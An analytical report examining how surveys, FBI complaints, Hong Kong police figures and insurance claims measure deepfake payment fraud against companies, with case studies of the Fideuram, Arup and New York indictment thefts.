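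Ironscales sells email security software and has an interest in persuading customers that deepfakes threaten them. Of its 500 respondents in 2025, 85% had seen attempts and 55% reported financial losses, with a mean above $280,000. Its definition of a deepfake included static images and doctored emails, so many of these incidents could be ordinary email fraud that didn't imitate anyone's voice or face.

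The reported losses are less credible than the reported attempts. If both percentages refer to all respondents, about 65% of the organisations that saw an attempt lost money. In the British survey, 19% of businesses that identified a breach or attack suffered any of the listed negative outcomes, such as stolen money, damaged systems or lost files. This large difference suggests that Ironscales' respondents mainly remembered the attempts that worked, or that "losses" included the cost of dealing with failed ones, though deepfakes may also be more effective than the average attack.

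The mean loss of $280,000 is another reason for doubt. If 55% of companies lost that much on average, every 100,000 companies would lose about $15 billion a year, which is more than Bitkom's estimate of what all German companies with ten or more employees lost to every kind of fraud. Ironscales' respondents may work for organisations that are much larger or more exposed than most, in which case their losses are a poor guide to those of companies in general. A few large thefts could also have raised the mean. With about 275 companies reporting losses, one theft of $25 million would add roughly $91,000 to it. A median, or the share of losses above $1 million, would be more informative.

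IBM, which sells security services, sponsors the Ponemon Institute's annual study of data breaches. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), more than a quarter of the 602 organisations studied reported AI-generated attacks, and these breaches cost an average of $6 million. Deepfake impersonation was the most common type of AI-enabled attack, at 45%, ahead of malware at 19% and phishing at 17%.

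All 602 organisations had suffered a breach, so the study can't show what share of companies experience one. If the 45% refers to organisations that reported AI-generated attacks, then deepfake impersonation affected a little over 11% of the breached organisations, and the share among companies in general would be lower. The announcement's title gives a share of malicious British breaches, but its text gives 22% as the share of British organisations that reported AI-generated attacks.

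The $6 million is an average for AI-driven breaches of all kinds, not just deepfake calls. The higher cost could be due to which companies were attacked rather than to the use of AI. IBM found AI-enabled attacks most concentrated in energy and financial services, which are also among the industries with the costliest breaches in the UK.

Press accounts differ about another widely repeated figure for 2025, that 62% of organisations had experienced AI attacks. It matches a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by Gartner, a company that sells research and advice to technology buyers. Gartner's figure was for deepfake attacks that either involved social engineering, such as the fake calls from executives described earlier, or exploited an automated process, such as a bank's software for checking a customer's face or voice. It therefore doesn't cover all AI attacks, and it may include some in which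 no employee took a call.

KPMG Canada, which sells advice on fraud and cybersecurity, surveyed 251 companies in February 2026. Even if it had chosen the companies at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about ±6 points, so a change of a few points from one year to the next would mean very little. Business surveys often recruit respondents from panels or client lists, which can introduce bias that the usual margin of error doesn't account for.

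### Why the results run from 8% to 85%

The surveys put different questions to different kinds of company, so their results could all be accurate and still disagree.

| Survey | Who took part | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, 2026 | 1,003 German companies with ten or more employees | Damage from deepfakes | 8% |
| DSIT, 2025/26 | 2,112 UK businesses, including the smallest | Impersonation in emails or online, with or without AI, including failed attempts | 12% |
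| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | AI-generated attacks of any kind | Over 25% |
| Ironscales, 2025 | 500 IT professionals | Losses from deepfakes, broadly defined | 55% |
| Gartner, 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders | Deepfake attacks on people or automated processes | 62% |
| Ironscales, 2025 | 500 IT professionals | Attempted deepfake attacks, broadly defined | 85% |

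Survey figures differ partly because some count attempts and others count damage. Even for ransomware, which is hard to overlook, Bitkom reports that 45% of German companies experienced an attack and 25% suffered damage. The gap should be wider for fraudulent calls, because an employee can end one by hanging up.

Company size also affects survey results, especially for attempts. Suppose every employee has a 0.2% chance of receiving a deepfake call in a year, independently of colleagues. A company with ten employees then has about a 2% chance of receiving at least one, while a company with 1,000 employees has about an 86% chance. Surveys of small and large firms would therefore report very different percentages, even though each employee faced the same risk. The British figures for impersonation show a milder version of this pattern, with 12% of all businesses identifying it, compared with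 38% of medium-sized and 47% of large ones.

Company size can't explain all of the difference between the British and German surveys, though. Only 1% of British businesses, and 7% of large ones, reported that ransomware had targeted their devices. In Germany, 25% of companies reported ransomware damage. The surveys cover slightly different periods, but it is hard to believe that the true risk differs this much between the two countries, so part of the gap must come from the questions, the respondents or the setting. Bitkom's interviewers asked about cyberattacks as part of a survey on theft, espionage and sabotage, which may have led respondents to treat incidents as more serious. If two large surveys disagree this much about ransomware, their deepfake figures can't be expected to apply from one country to another.

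The person who answers a survey may not know about all the fraudulent calls a company received. Most of these surveys question people in IT or security, while fraudsters who want a payment usually call someone in accounting. An IT manager can look up how many emails the company's filter blocked, but those records don't include a call to an accountant's mobile phone. In a large company, the manager may hear only about calls that caused trouble. The survey would then miss failed attempts and overstate the success rate. Finance staff would be better placed to report fake payment requests, and help-desk staff to report callers who wanted a password reset.

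Respondents also have to remember a whole year of incidents. In the UK, 29% of businesses that had identified breaches or attacks experienced them at least weekly, and nobody can recall each of those accurately. Respondents may also include a dramatic call from 15 months ago because it seems more recent than it was. Forgetting lowers the count and misdating raises it, so it is unclear whether the total is too high or too low.

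The hardest problem is that companies may not know whether a caller used AI. Few companies record the calls their accountants receive, so a company that reports a deepfake has often inferred it because the voice sounded right and the request was false, as the British energy company did.

Because deepfake damage is still uncommon, a small rate of mistaken answers can badly distort survey results. The share of companies reporting such damage to Bitkom could have risen from 4% in 2025 to 8% in 2026 without any increase in victims. Suppose that deepfakes damaged 3% of companies in each year, and that all of these companies knew it. The survey would have produced the same results if 1% of the other companies wrongly blamed a deepfake for some other incident in 2025, and 5% did so in 2026 after a year of news about cloned voices.

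Nothing in the survey shows that this happened, and some victims may have made the opposite error by mistaking a cloned voice for an ordinary impostor's. Others may not yet have discovered the fraud. Bitkom could reduce the uncertainty by asking the companies that reported deepfake damage (about 80 in 2026) whether they had a recording, whether anyone had analysed it, and whether the person imitated had confirmed that the call was fake. That confirmation would prove the impersonation, but only technical evidence or a captured fraudster's equipment could show that AI had produced the voice.

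## What police, insurance and incident-response records show

In the first five months of 2024, Hong Kong police received two reports of companies losing money to a deepfaked executive. Those two cases made up about 0.015% of online fraud reports but 9% of the money lost, so their share of losses was about 600 times their share of reports. Among the business email compromise complaints that the FBI received in 2025, those that mention AI had a share of losses 1.8 times their share of complaints. The two ratios are too far apart for either to serve as a general estimate.

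These records count reported cases, often with the amount lost, so they depend less on memory than surveys do. But an employee who hangs up on a fraudster seldom files a complaint or an insurance claim, which means the figures are shares of reported cases, not of all attacks. Dividing deepfakes' share of losses by their share of cases gives the average loss in a deepfake case relative to the average loss in all cases. This ratio doesn't measure how often deepfake calls succeed.

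### Complaints to the FBI

In 2025 the FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, 16% more than in 2024, and the reported losses rose 10% to $3.05 billion. The FBI's definition includes the compromise of phone numbers and virtual meeting applications, so a deepfake video call that leads to a bank transfer can count as business email compromise.

The FBI also counted 22,364 "AI related" complaints of all kinds, with losses of $893 million. It did not record this label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend data yet. The label means only that the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the definition doesn't require anyone to test a recording.

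As a result, the label covers much more than deepfakes. It includes emails written by a chatbot and presumably also websites that cheated investors by promising profits from AI trading. It also leaves out all cases where the victim never suspected AI.

| FBI category, 2025 | Share of complaints labelled AI-related | Share of losses labelled AI-related | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 22,364 of 1,008,597 (2.2%) | $893m of $20.88bn (4.3%) | 1.9 |
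| Business email compromise | 135 of 24,768 (0.55%) | $30.3m of $3.05bn (0.99%) | 1.8 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 of 191,561 (0.42%) | $10.3m of $216m (4.8%) | 11 |
| Data breach | 60 of 3,963 (1.5%) | $4.3m of $435m (1.0%) | 0.7 |

Investment fraud is the main reason the ratio is as high as 1.9. It makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, and its victims are mostly people investing their own savings. Excluding investment fraud, AI-related cases make up 1.9% of complaints and 2.1% of losses, which lowers the ratio to 1.1.

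Business email compromise is the most relevant category for companies, although some of its victims are individuals. The 135 AI-related complaints had losses of $30.3 million, an average of about $224,000, compared with $122,000 for the others. At the lower average, the total would have been $16.5 million, so a single theft of $14 million could explain the difference. One additional theft of $25 million would have raised the ratio of the two averages from 1.8 to 3.3. With so few cases, the ratio depends heavily on whether a very large theft occurred that year and whether the victim mentioned AI.

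The ratio of 11 for phishing and spoofing is no more reliable. Most complaints in that category involve little or no money, so the average loss is only about $1,100, and a few large losses among the 803 AI-related complaints would be enough to produce that ratio.

The 135 complaints are probably a small fraction of the cases. The US indictment mentioned earlier accuses three people of stealing about $129 million by imitating executives with AI, more than four times the AI-related losses reported for business email compromise in 2025. Unless most of those thefts happened in other years or outside the United States, many victims must have complained without mentioning AI or not complained at all.

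The FBI also believes that many victims don't realise AI was involved. It points to the gap between AI-related investment losses, which were $632 million, and all investment losses, which exceeded $8 billion. But the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023. In the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the security secretary listed every case up to the end of May 2024. There were three:

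- a gang that used face-swapping software to apply for online loans in other people's names, involving HK$200,000
- a company that lost about HK$200 million (about US$26 million) in January 2024 after an employee joined a fake video conference
- a trading company that lost nearly HK$4 million in May 2024 in a similar way

A legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024, but the police received one such case in that quarter.

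Lo (2024) reported in the South China Morning Post that police handled 13,097 online fraud reports between January and May 2024, with losses of HK$2.2 billion. The ratio for the two company cases in those months is therefore:

- share of cases: 2 ÷ 13,097 = 0.0153%
- share of losses: HK$204 million ÷ HK$2,200 million = 9.3%
- ratio: 9.3 ÷ 0.0153 ≈ 600

Losses rose 37% from a year earlier, while the number of reports rose less than 1%. A police insider partly attributed the increase in losses to the two deepfake cases, which account for about a third of it.

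This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether deepfakes cause losses out of proportion to their number. The ratio is very high, but almost entirely because of one HK$200 million theft. Without that theft, it is about 26.

Later records are harder to use. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21* reports three deepfake fraud cases for January to November 2024. In the additional case, which involved more than HK$360 million, a criminal syndicate used deepfakes in online dating to lure people into cryptocurrency investments. Including it would raise deepfakes' share of the losses, even though it was not an attack on a company.

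The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that Hong Kong recorded 32,142 frauds in the first nine months of 2025, with losses of HK$5.64 billion. In the largest, scammers took HK$145 million by using a deepfake to impersonate an acquaintance of the victim and redirect transfers of virtual assets. That loss was over 800 times the average, but the largest fraud in any period will be far above the average whatever method the criminals used.

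Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake scams between January and May 2026. The Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports 11,565 technology crimes for those months, with losses of HK$2.07 billion.

Across these months and the same months of 2024, two of about 24,700 cases were deepfake attacks on companies, and they accounted for HK$204 million of about HK$4.3 billion in losses. The categories differ slightly, since one covers online fraud and the other all technology crime. The ratio of the average deepfake loss to the average loss overall hardly changes, at about 590, but deepfakes' share of the losses falls from 9.3% to 4.8%. The ratio can therefore stay high while the total damage shrinks, so a company deciding how much to spend on protection needs both figures.

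The police may also be missing cases. The security secretary's reply describes deepfakes as falsified images, although the HK$200 million fraud also used an executive's voice. If an accountant paid after an ordinary phone call in a cloned voice, the case might not appear in the statistics.

Singapore has no comparable count, so no ratio can be computed for it. The minister told parliament that police did not track such cases and that the number of reports was "not high" (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Number of Scams Perpetuated Through Deepfake Video and Images*, 2024). Two years later police still did not track them. The minister explained that identifying AI-generated content typically takes a detailed forensic examination, which not every investigation needs and which may be inconclusive (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated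 deepfake content impersonating public figures*, 2026). Police in other countries face the same difficulty, which is a reason to treat their counts with caution.

### Intrusions that began with a phone call

Mandiant, a security firm that is part of Google, investigates computer break-ins and records how the attackers first got in. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that 11% of intrusions in 2025 began with voice phishing, second to the exploitation of software flaws at 32%. These percentages cover only investigations that identified the way in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A phone call leaves fewer traces on a computer than a malicious email does, so calls may be more common among the unexplained cases.

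Voice phishing was even more common in attacks on cloud systems, the computing and storage that companies rent from a provider. SecurityWeek reports that 23% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated began with voice phishing, compared with 15% for email phishing, largely because of two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider.

None of these percentages measures the use of synthetic voices. Mandiant describes interactive phishing as having "a live person steering the conversation", according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026). That person might use a voice clone, but many callers who pose as the IT department don't need to sound like a particular person. The percentages also come without loss figures, so the disproportion ratio cannot be calculated for voice phishing, let alone for deepfakes.

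Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on a wider range of incidents, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in the 2026 edition. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of them, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which is close to Mandiant's figure. *Verizon DBIR 2026*, from the security vendor Retarus, puts social engineering at 16% of breaches, and *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigation Report* (2026), from the security vendor NINJIO, attributes around a quarter of social engineering to phones. Together, these figures suggest that about 4% of breaches came through phone calls or text messages. That is well below Mandiant's 11%, probably in part because companies hire Mandiant for serious intrusions. Again, there are no matching loss figures, so a ratio can't be calculated.

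The same report is also widely quoted for a 40% higher success rate for attacks by phone. That figure compares click rates in phishing simulations (Verizon, 2026), so it does not measure how often real callers succeed or how much they steal.

In IBM's (2026) study of 602 breached organisations, AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, a ratio of 1.2. If a quarter of breaches were AI-enabled, they would account for about 30% of the costs. Calculating the ratio for deepfake impersonation alone would require the average cost of those breaches.

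Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives two more averages from the study, for methods that may or may not involve AI:

- voice and text-message phishing: 17% of attacks, $5.29 million each, ratio 5.29 ÷ 4.99 = 1.06
- other social engineering, such as impersonating help-desk staff: 13% of attacks, $5.23 million each, ratio 5.23 ÷ 4.99 = 1.05

In this study, breaches that start with an impostor cost about as much on average as other breaches. The averages may be so similar partly because the study covered only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records. It left out the largest breaches, so it can't show whether one method leads to catastrophes more often than another.

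### Insurance claims

Insurers have better figures for losses, because they have to decide what to pay. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* examined 69,683 American cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Among claims with a recorded loss, half exceeded $83,000, a tenth exceeded $920,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $5 million. The study deliberately omits the exact average but reports that it has seven figures. The average is therefore at least 12 times the median, which confirms that cyber losses are heavy-tailed.

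Incident types such as ransomware and business email compromise don't show whether a caller used a synthetic voice, so they can't give a ratio for deepfakes. But they can show how much the ratio depends on who keeps the record. The HIPAA Journal gives the shares of cases and costs for healthcare claims in the same study.

| | FBI complaints, 2025 | Healthcare insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 2.5% of cases, 14.6% of losses: ratio 5.9 | 22% of cases, 10% of costs: ratio 0.5 |
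| Ransomware | 0.36% of cases, 0.15% of losses: ratio 0.4 | 39% of cases, 60% of costs: ratio 1.5 |

Email fraud is unusually costly and ransomware unusually cheap in the FBI's figures, while the insurance claims show the reverse. Healthcare may differ from other industries, but much of the disagreement comes from what each organisation counts. The FBI's ransomware losses normally exclude lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and outside help, which insurers often cover. Some victims also report no loss at all to the FBI. The FBI receives a great many complaints about small losses, which make a typical email fraud look very large by comparison, whereas companies claim on insurance only for incidents that cost enough to justify a claim.

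A $200,000 transfer prompted by a deepfake call would therefore look large among FBI complaints but might look ordinary among insurance claims. If the same call let ransomware into the network, insurers might record a large loss and the FBI a small one or none.

Insurers also categorize payment fraud differently. Lerner (2026) reports in *Business email compromise tops cyber claims* that business email compromise made up 31% of 2025 claims at the insurer Coalition, funds transfer fraud 27% and ransomware 21%. Coalition counts funds transfer fraud separately, so its email category may consist largely of mailbox hijackings in which no money was sent. Payment fraud is clearly a routine insurance claim, but these figures are only shares of claims, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio.

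### Which errors raise the ratio and which lower it

Counts of deepfake cases are probably too low because victims and investigators often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic, but undercounting doesn't necessarily distort the ratio of AI's share of losses to its share of complaints. Suppose ten times as many of the email-fraud complaints to the FBI involved AI as victims reported, and the overlooked cases had the same average loss. AI would then account for 1,350 complaints (5.5%) and $303 million in losses (9.9%), and the ratio would still be 1.8.

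The overlooked cases change the ratio only if their losses are unusually small or unusually large, and small losses are more likely. A company that loses $10 million has good reason to hire investigators to find out how the fraud worked, while one that loses $10,000 may write off the loss. Deepfakes would then be identified mainly in large thefts, which would push the ratio up.

Mistaken reports of AI usually push the ratio towards 1, because they mix ordinary frauds in with the deepfakes. If half of the FBI's 135 cases were ordinary email frauds with ordinary losses, the average loss in the rest would be about $326,000 and the true ratio would be about 2.6.

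Underreporting probably lowers the ratio. A bank that loses millions to a fake executive may keep the loss secret to protect its reputation, and if such victims are more secretive than others, the records lack some of the costliest deepfake cases. Companies also leave many small losses unreported because reporting them isn't worth the trouble. Most of these are ordinary frauds, so their absence raises the average for all cases and makes deepfakes look less exceptional.

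Overlapping categories lower the ratio too, since the figures for ransomware and data breaches may include intrusions that began with a cloned voice.

Insurance records also understate losses because policies limit what the insurer pays. Only about 0.7% of the claims in Verizon's study reached the policy limit, but these include some of the largest losses, and lower limits apply to particular costs such as extortion. The records cover only insured companies, and the effect of this is less clear. Those companies may have stricter payment rules than others and lose less, or they may be richer and lose more.

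If deepfake callers target richer companies, the ratio will be higher even if the voice makes no difference. In Verizon's study, the median loss was about $283,000 for companies with revenue above $250 million and $38,000 for those below $25 million.

The largest upward bias in the Hong Kong ratio comes from comparing company frauds with everything else people report to the police. Of the 31,571 technology crimes the Hong Kong Legislative Council lists for 2025, 12,505 were online shopping frauds, most presumably against consumers. Only 128 were email scams, the category most like executive impersonation. The Council's figures do not break down losses by category.

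The FBI's average loss for business email compromise, about $123,000 or HK$960,000, can serve as a rough substitute. The two Hong Kong companies lost an average of HK$102 million, about 106 times as much. The one that lost HK$4 million lost about four times the FBI average.

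## Payment fraud cases

Police and insurers record the size of a loss but seldom why anyone sent the money. Three cases from 2024 to 2026 offer more detail: the theft of €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram, the theft of HK$200 million from the engineering company Arup, and an alleged series of thefts totalling $129 million. The Arup theft accounts for most of the company losses to deepfakes recorded in Hong Kong. In all three cases, the fraudsters made contact in writing and used a synthetic voice or face to impersonate someone the victim might recognise.

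### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. On 23 February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) is the most detailed account and draws on a seizure order from the Court of Milan. Molesini didn't associate the number with Messina, but the message's familiar tone and references convinced him. The pretext was that Intesa was buying a foreign bank and the payments had to go through Fideuram to keep the deal from leaking. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the pretext for using Fideuram was instead technical problems at Intesa.

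Molesini then took a phone call from a man who sounded like the head of the Italian office of A&O Shearman, an international law firm. Molesini knew this lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. The caller asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent him a power of attorney, apparently signed by Intesa's top managers, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead. The real lawyer knew nothing about it. The payment instructions totalled close to €100 million, which Il Post describes as normal for such a deal and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion.

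The payments also needed Fideuram's head of finance and treasury. Someone posing as the company's chief executive had separately told him on WhatsApp that Molesini would be in touch about urgent, confidential transfers. When Molesini did get in touch, that seemed to confirm the message. Molesini was the real chairman and believed in the deal, so even perfect deepfake detection would have found nothing wrong with their conversation.

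The first money left the bank on the day of the first message. These are the transfers in the court's account, with the amount for 24 February calculated from the total:

| Date | Transfers | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | A Portuguese company with an account at Banco BPI | €4.98 million |
| 24 February | 6 | Other Portuguese companies | about €47.6 million |
| 25 February | 4 | A company with an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong | €42.565 million |
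| Total | 11 | | €95.18 million |

Press reports describe the money as going mainly to China and Hong Kong, but by these figures Portuguese companies received 55% of it.

On 25 February Banco BPI warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious, and Fideuram's own checks then exposed the fraud. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) credits Fideuram with detecting the irregularities quickly but doesn't mention Banco BPI's warning.

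Reuters' sources put the recovered money at roughly €53 million and the missing money at €36 million, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. The court's figures account for the full amount: €42.565 million came back from Hong Kong, the authorities froze €13.1 million in Portugal, and about €39.5 million is missing. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same figure for the missing money. Reuters' lower figures are probably rounded minimums, since Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports "over" €40 million blocked in China and "at least" €36 million still to be traced. Reuters' €53 million also seems to include the frozen money, so the bank may not have all of it back.

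Fideuram recovered everything it had sent on the last day, but the authorities could freeze only a quarter of what it had sent to Portuguese companies on the first two days. This is consistent with recovery becoming harder with every hour, though the banks and countries also differed. Some of the missing money passed through Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then a Canadian money-transfer platform and two Bitcoin wallets, according to Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026), an extract from the newspaper Corriere della Sera.

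Milan prosecutors are investigating a 48-year-old man, but the name they have may be fictitious. The evidence linking him to the case is weak. At least $4,260 of the converted money reached an online casino account in that name. Williams notes that a man of the same name was sentenced to 43 months in prison in the United States in 2018 for his part in a ring that posed as executives and invented secret takeovers. That conviction shows that fraudsters used the secret-takeover story before voice cloning became easy, but it doesn't prove that the convicted man had anything to do with Fideuram.

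The evidence that the caller used AI is weaker than the headlines suggest. Reuters relies on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. The press accounts don't mention a recording of the call or a forensic analysis. A voice clone is still likely, because Molesini recognized the voice and few human mimics could imitate a lawyer well enough to fool an acquaintance. Only the lawyer's voice may have been cloned, since the person posing as Messina apparently only wrote.

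### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of imitating executives and lawyers to take about $129 million from companies around the world. Each man faces seven counts of wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). Police arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September. The US extradition requests are pending, and no court has tested the allegations.

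The announcement of the charges, the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), has caused some confusion by its choice of words. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but here it simply replaces "artificial intelligence", the term in the indictment itself. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) attributes the wording to an order from President Trump. (The $190 million in that title is the same $129 million in Australian dollars.)

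In one attempt in the alleged scheme, an employee of a New York investment bank received an email on 8 October 2024, apparently from the chief executive, about joining a confidential deal. The sender used an electronic signature service, attached a nondisclosure agreement and told the employee to phone a named outside lawyer about a "compliance call" that day. According to Brinsa, targeted employees usually then received a phone or video call in which AI imitated the chief executive's voice, and sometimes his image, before they spoke to the supposed lawyer, who eventually told them where to send the money.

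The group generally used the names of real lawyers, often at one of the world's 50 largest firms. An employee who looked up the name would have found a real lawyer but still not known whether that lawyer was the caller.

Soall allegedly posed as the lawyer, reading from the handwritten script, which included an answer about other signatories that discouraged employees from consulting colleagues. According to the script, secrecy was also needed because the company being acquired was publicly listed, so "confidentiality is a greater priority", and loose talk might lead to insider trading. Finance staff know that such rules exist, so an employee who kept quiet could feel that he was complying with the law, whereas an order from the boss to tell nobody might have seemed odd.

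The employee at the investment bank believed the story and authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. Edelson (2026) writes in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that this happened at the last moment. According to Brinsa, the indictment doesn't explain why the back office acted, so the cause could have been a routine check, an unfamiliar recipient or one suspicious clerk. The reason matters to other banks because a routine check would probably work again, while a lucky suspicion might not.

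About a month later, a bank in Rhode Island allegedly lost $2.68 million to the same approach. The other listed losses appear in ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026):

| Alleged victim | Loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11.58 million |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5.24 million |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4.83 million |
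| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4.64 million |
| Hospital system, California | $2.97 million |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2.68 million |

The six losses add up to $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total, and average $5.3 million. Press accounts of the indictment do not give the number of companies robbed. There were about 24 victims if the others lost as much on average, and about 100 if the others averaged only $1 million. The group allegedly targeted "thousands" of companies. If that means at least 2,000, even 100 victims would be at most 5% of the targets.

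That percentage doesn't measure how often the deepfake calls worked, because many of the targets may have ignored the first email and never heard a synthetic voice. Emailing was an easy way to find employees willing to cooperate, and the group could then call only those who replied. Calculating the calls' success rate would require the number of employees who took a call.

The amounts may support the earlier suggestion that approval limits determine how much a fraudster can take. Including the stopped transfer, three of the seven amounts are between $2.6 million and $3 million, and two more are between $4.6 million and $4.9 million. Fideuram's first transfer was €4.98 million. This pattern would fit approval limits of three and five million, but the companies' limits aren't public, seven amounts are too few to rule out coincidence, and the listed losses may combine several transfers.

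The money allegedly went to accounts in several countries, including Spain, Portugal, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China, before the group converted it into cryptocurrency. Reports on the indictment mention no recovered funds. Edelson reports that Hazan boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years, over three times what the scheme took according to the indictment. If that was true, much of the money must have come from other crimes, but Hazan was advertising his services and had reason to exaggerate.

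The indictment carries more weight than an anonymous tip on the use of AI because it is a formal accusation, but the Justice Department did not name any software in its release. A trial could settle whether AI was used if prosecutors produce recordings, or voice models from the defendants' computers.

It is also unclear whether AI was used for the lawyers' voices as well as the executives'. Prosecutors refer to imitation of both. But Soall allegedly posed mainly as lawyers from the United Kingdom, where he has lived, which would make more sense if he was using his own voice. The employees had presumably never spoken to these lawyers, so there was no familiar voice to copy.

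The scheme closely resembles the Fideuram fraud. Both involved a confidentiality agreement and the impersonation of a lawyer at a large firm. The alleged thefts ran from July 2024 to February 2026, the month Fideuram lost its money. These similarities are weak evidence of a common culprit, because many gangs have used the story of a secret acquisition and the suspect in Milan is not one of the three men charged in New York.

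### Arup, January 2024

The Hong Kong case is older and the best known of the three. An employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud but was then invited to a video conference, where a fake chief financial officer confirmed the request in front of other colleagues, who were also fake.

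The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million to five Hong Kong bank accounts, according to the city's police. The employee later discovered the fraud by checking with head office. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

News reports describe the Arup theft so differently that it can look like more than one case. Il Post reports that a financial institution lost $25 million, and Information Age reports that about 40 million Australian dollars was taken from an unnamed multinational. Both sums are roughly HK$200 million. Neither report mentions any recovery, so HK$200 million is best treated as the gross loss.

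Police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the executives in advance and used AI to add the voices. If so, the fraudsters didn't need software that converts a face or voice live, and the fake participants could give instructions but couldn't have answered many questions. This limitation is harder to notice in a group meeting, because a junior employee might not expect to say much while senior colleagues are talking.

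The employee made many transfers, averaging about HK$13 million ($1.7 million), and could have stopped after any of them. But someone who has accepted that a transaction is real has little reason to reconsider it before each later payment. Fideuram's eleven transfers over three days followed the same pattern.

### How much depended on the voice or face

| | Fideuram | New York indictment (alleged) | Arup |
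|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | WhatsApp message | Email through a signature service | Written message |
| Synthetic voice or face | A lawyer the chairman knew | The victim's chief executive | The chief financial officer and colleagues |
| Who sent or approved the money | Head of finance, on the chairman's instruction | Usually an accounting employee | An employee in Hong Kong |
| Amount sent | €95.18 million | About $129 million in all | About HK$200 million |
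| What exposed or stopped it | A receiving bank's warning and internal checks | In one attempt, the back office | The employee's check with head office |
| Evidence for AI | Unnamed sources | Prosecutors' allegation | Statements by police and the company |

The Arup case is the strongest example of a deepfake persuading someone to pay. The employee distrusted the written message but paid after the video meeting. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, although it relies on the account of the employee, who had sent HK$200 million to criminals and so had good reason to stress how convincing the fake was. The case also doesn't show that video was necessary, since a skilled human impostor might have removed the same doubts by phone.

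The cloned voice was one of several things that made the Fideuram fraud convincing. Molesini had accepted a message from an unfamiliar number before he heard the lawyer, so the fraudsters' knowledge of the company and its people had already largely persuaded him. The voice then made the lawyer's involvement credible, because Molesini knew him. Without it, the fraudsters could have chosen a lawyer Molesini had never met, as the New York group allegedly did with its victims. That might have worked less well, but we can't tell how much less from one case.

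As far as the published accounts show, the finance head heard no synthetic voice. A text message was enough to prepare him for a genuine request from his chairman. The fraud therefore needed AI to deceive at most one of the two people involved in the payments.

In the New York case, the cloned voice probably mattered more for some victims than for others. An accountant who speaks to the chief executive every week would notice a stranger's voice, so a clone would help a great deal. At a large hospital system, an accountant might have heard the chief executive only at staff meetings, and a confident impostor without a clone might have done almost as well. The documents, the lawyer and the demand for secrecy apparently varied little between victims.

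Large thefts of this kind are also reported without any mention of AI. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) lists earlier frauds that cost the Italian companies Sisal €5.5 million and Maire Tecnimont €18 million, and presents the cloned voice as what makes the Fideuram case different. These frauds and the €38 million theft in Paris described earlier show that human impostors can steal tens of millions of euros. Deepfakes may have made each of the newer frauds more likely to succeed, but the size of the thefts isn't evidence of this, because the amounts depended mainly on how much the victims could send and how soon someone intervened.

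In the three cases, people became suspicious of the transactions or asked someone outside the deception. Nobody reportedly uncovered the fraud by noticing that a voice or face was synthetic.

### One large theft and the survey average

Fideuram's gross loss from the theft was about $108 million, some 386 times the average loss of $280,000 in the Ironscales survey. The missing €39.5 million alone is about 160 times that average.

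The theft was also larger than the survey's combined losses of roughly $77 million. One more respondent with Fideuram's gross loss would have raised the average loss to about $670,000.

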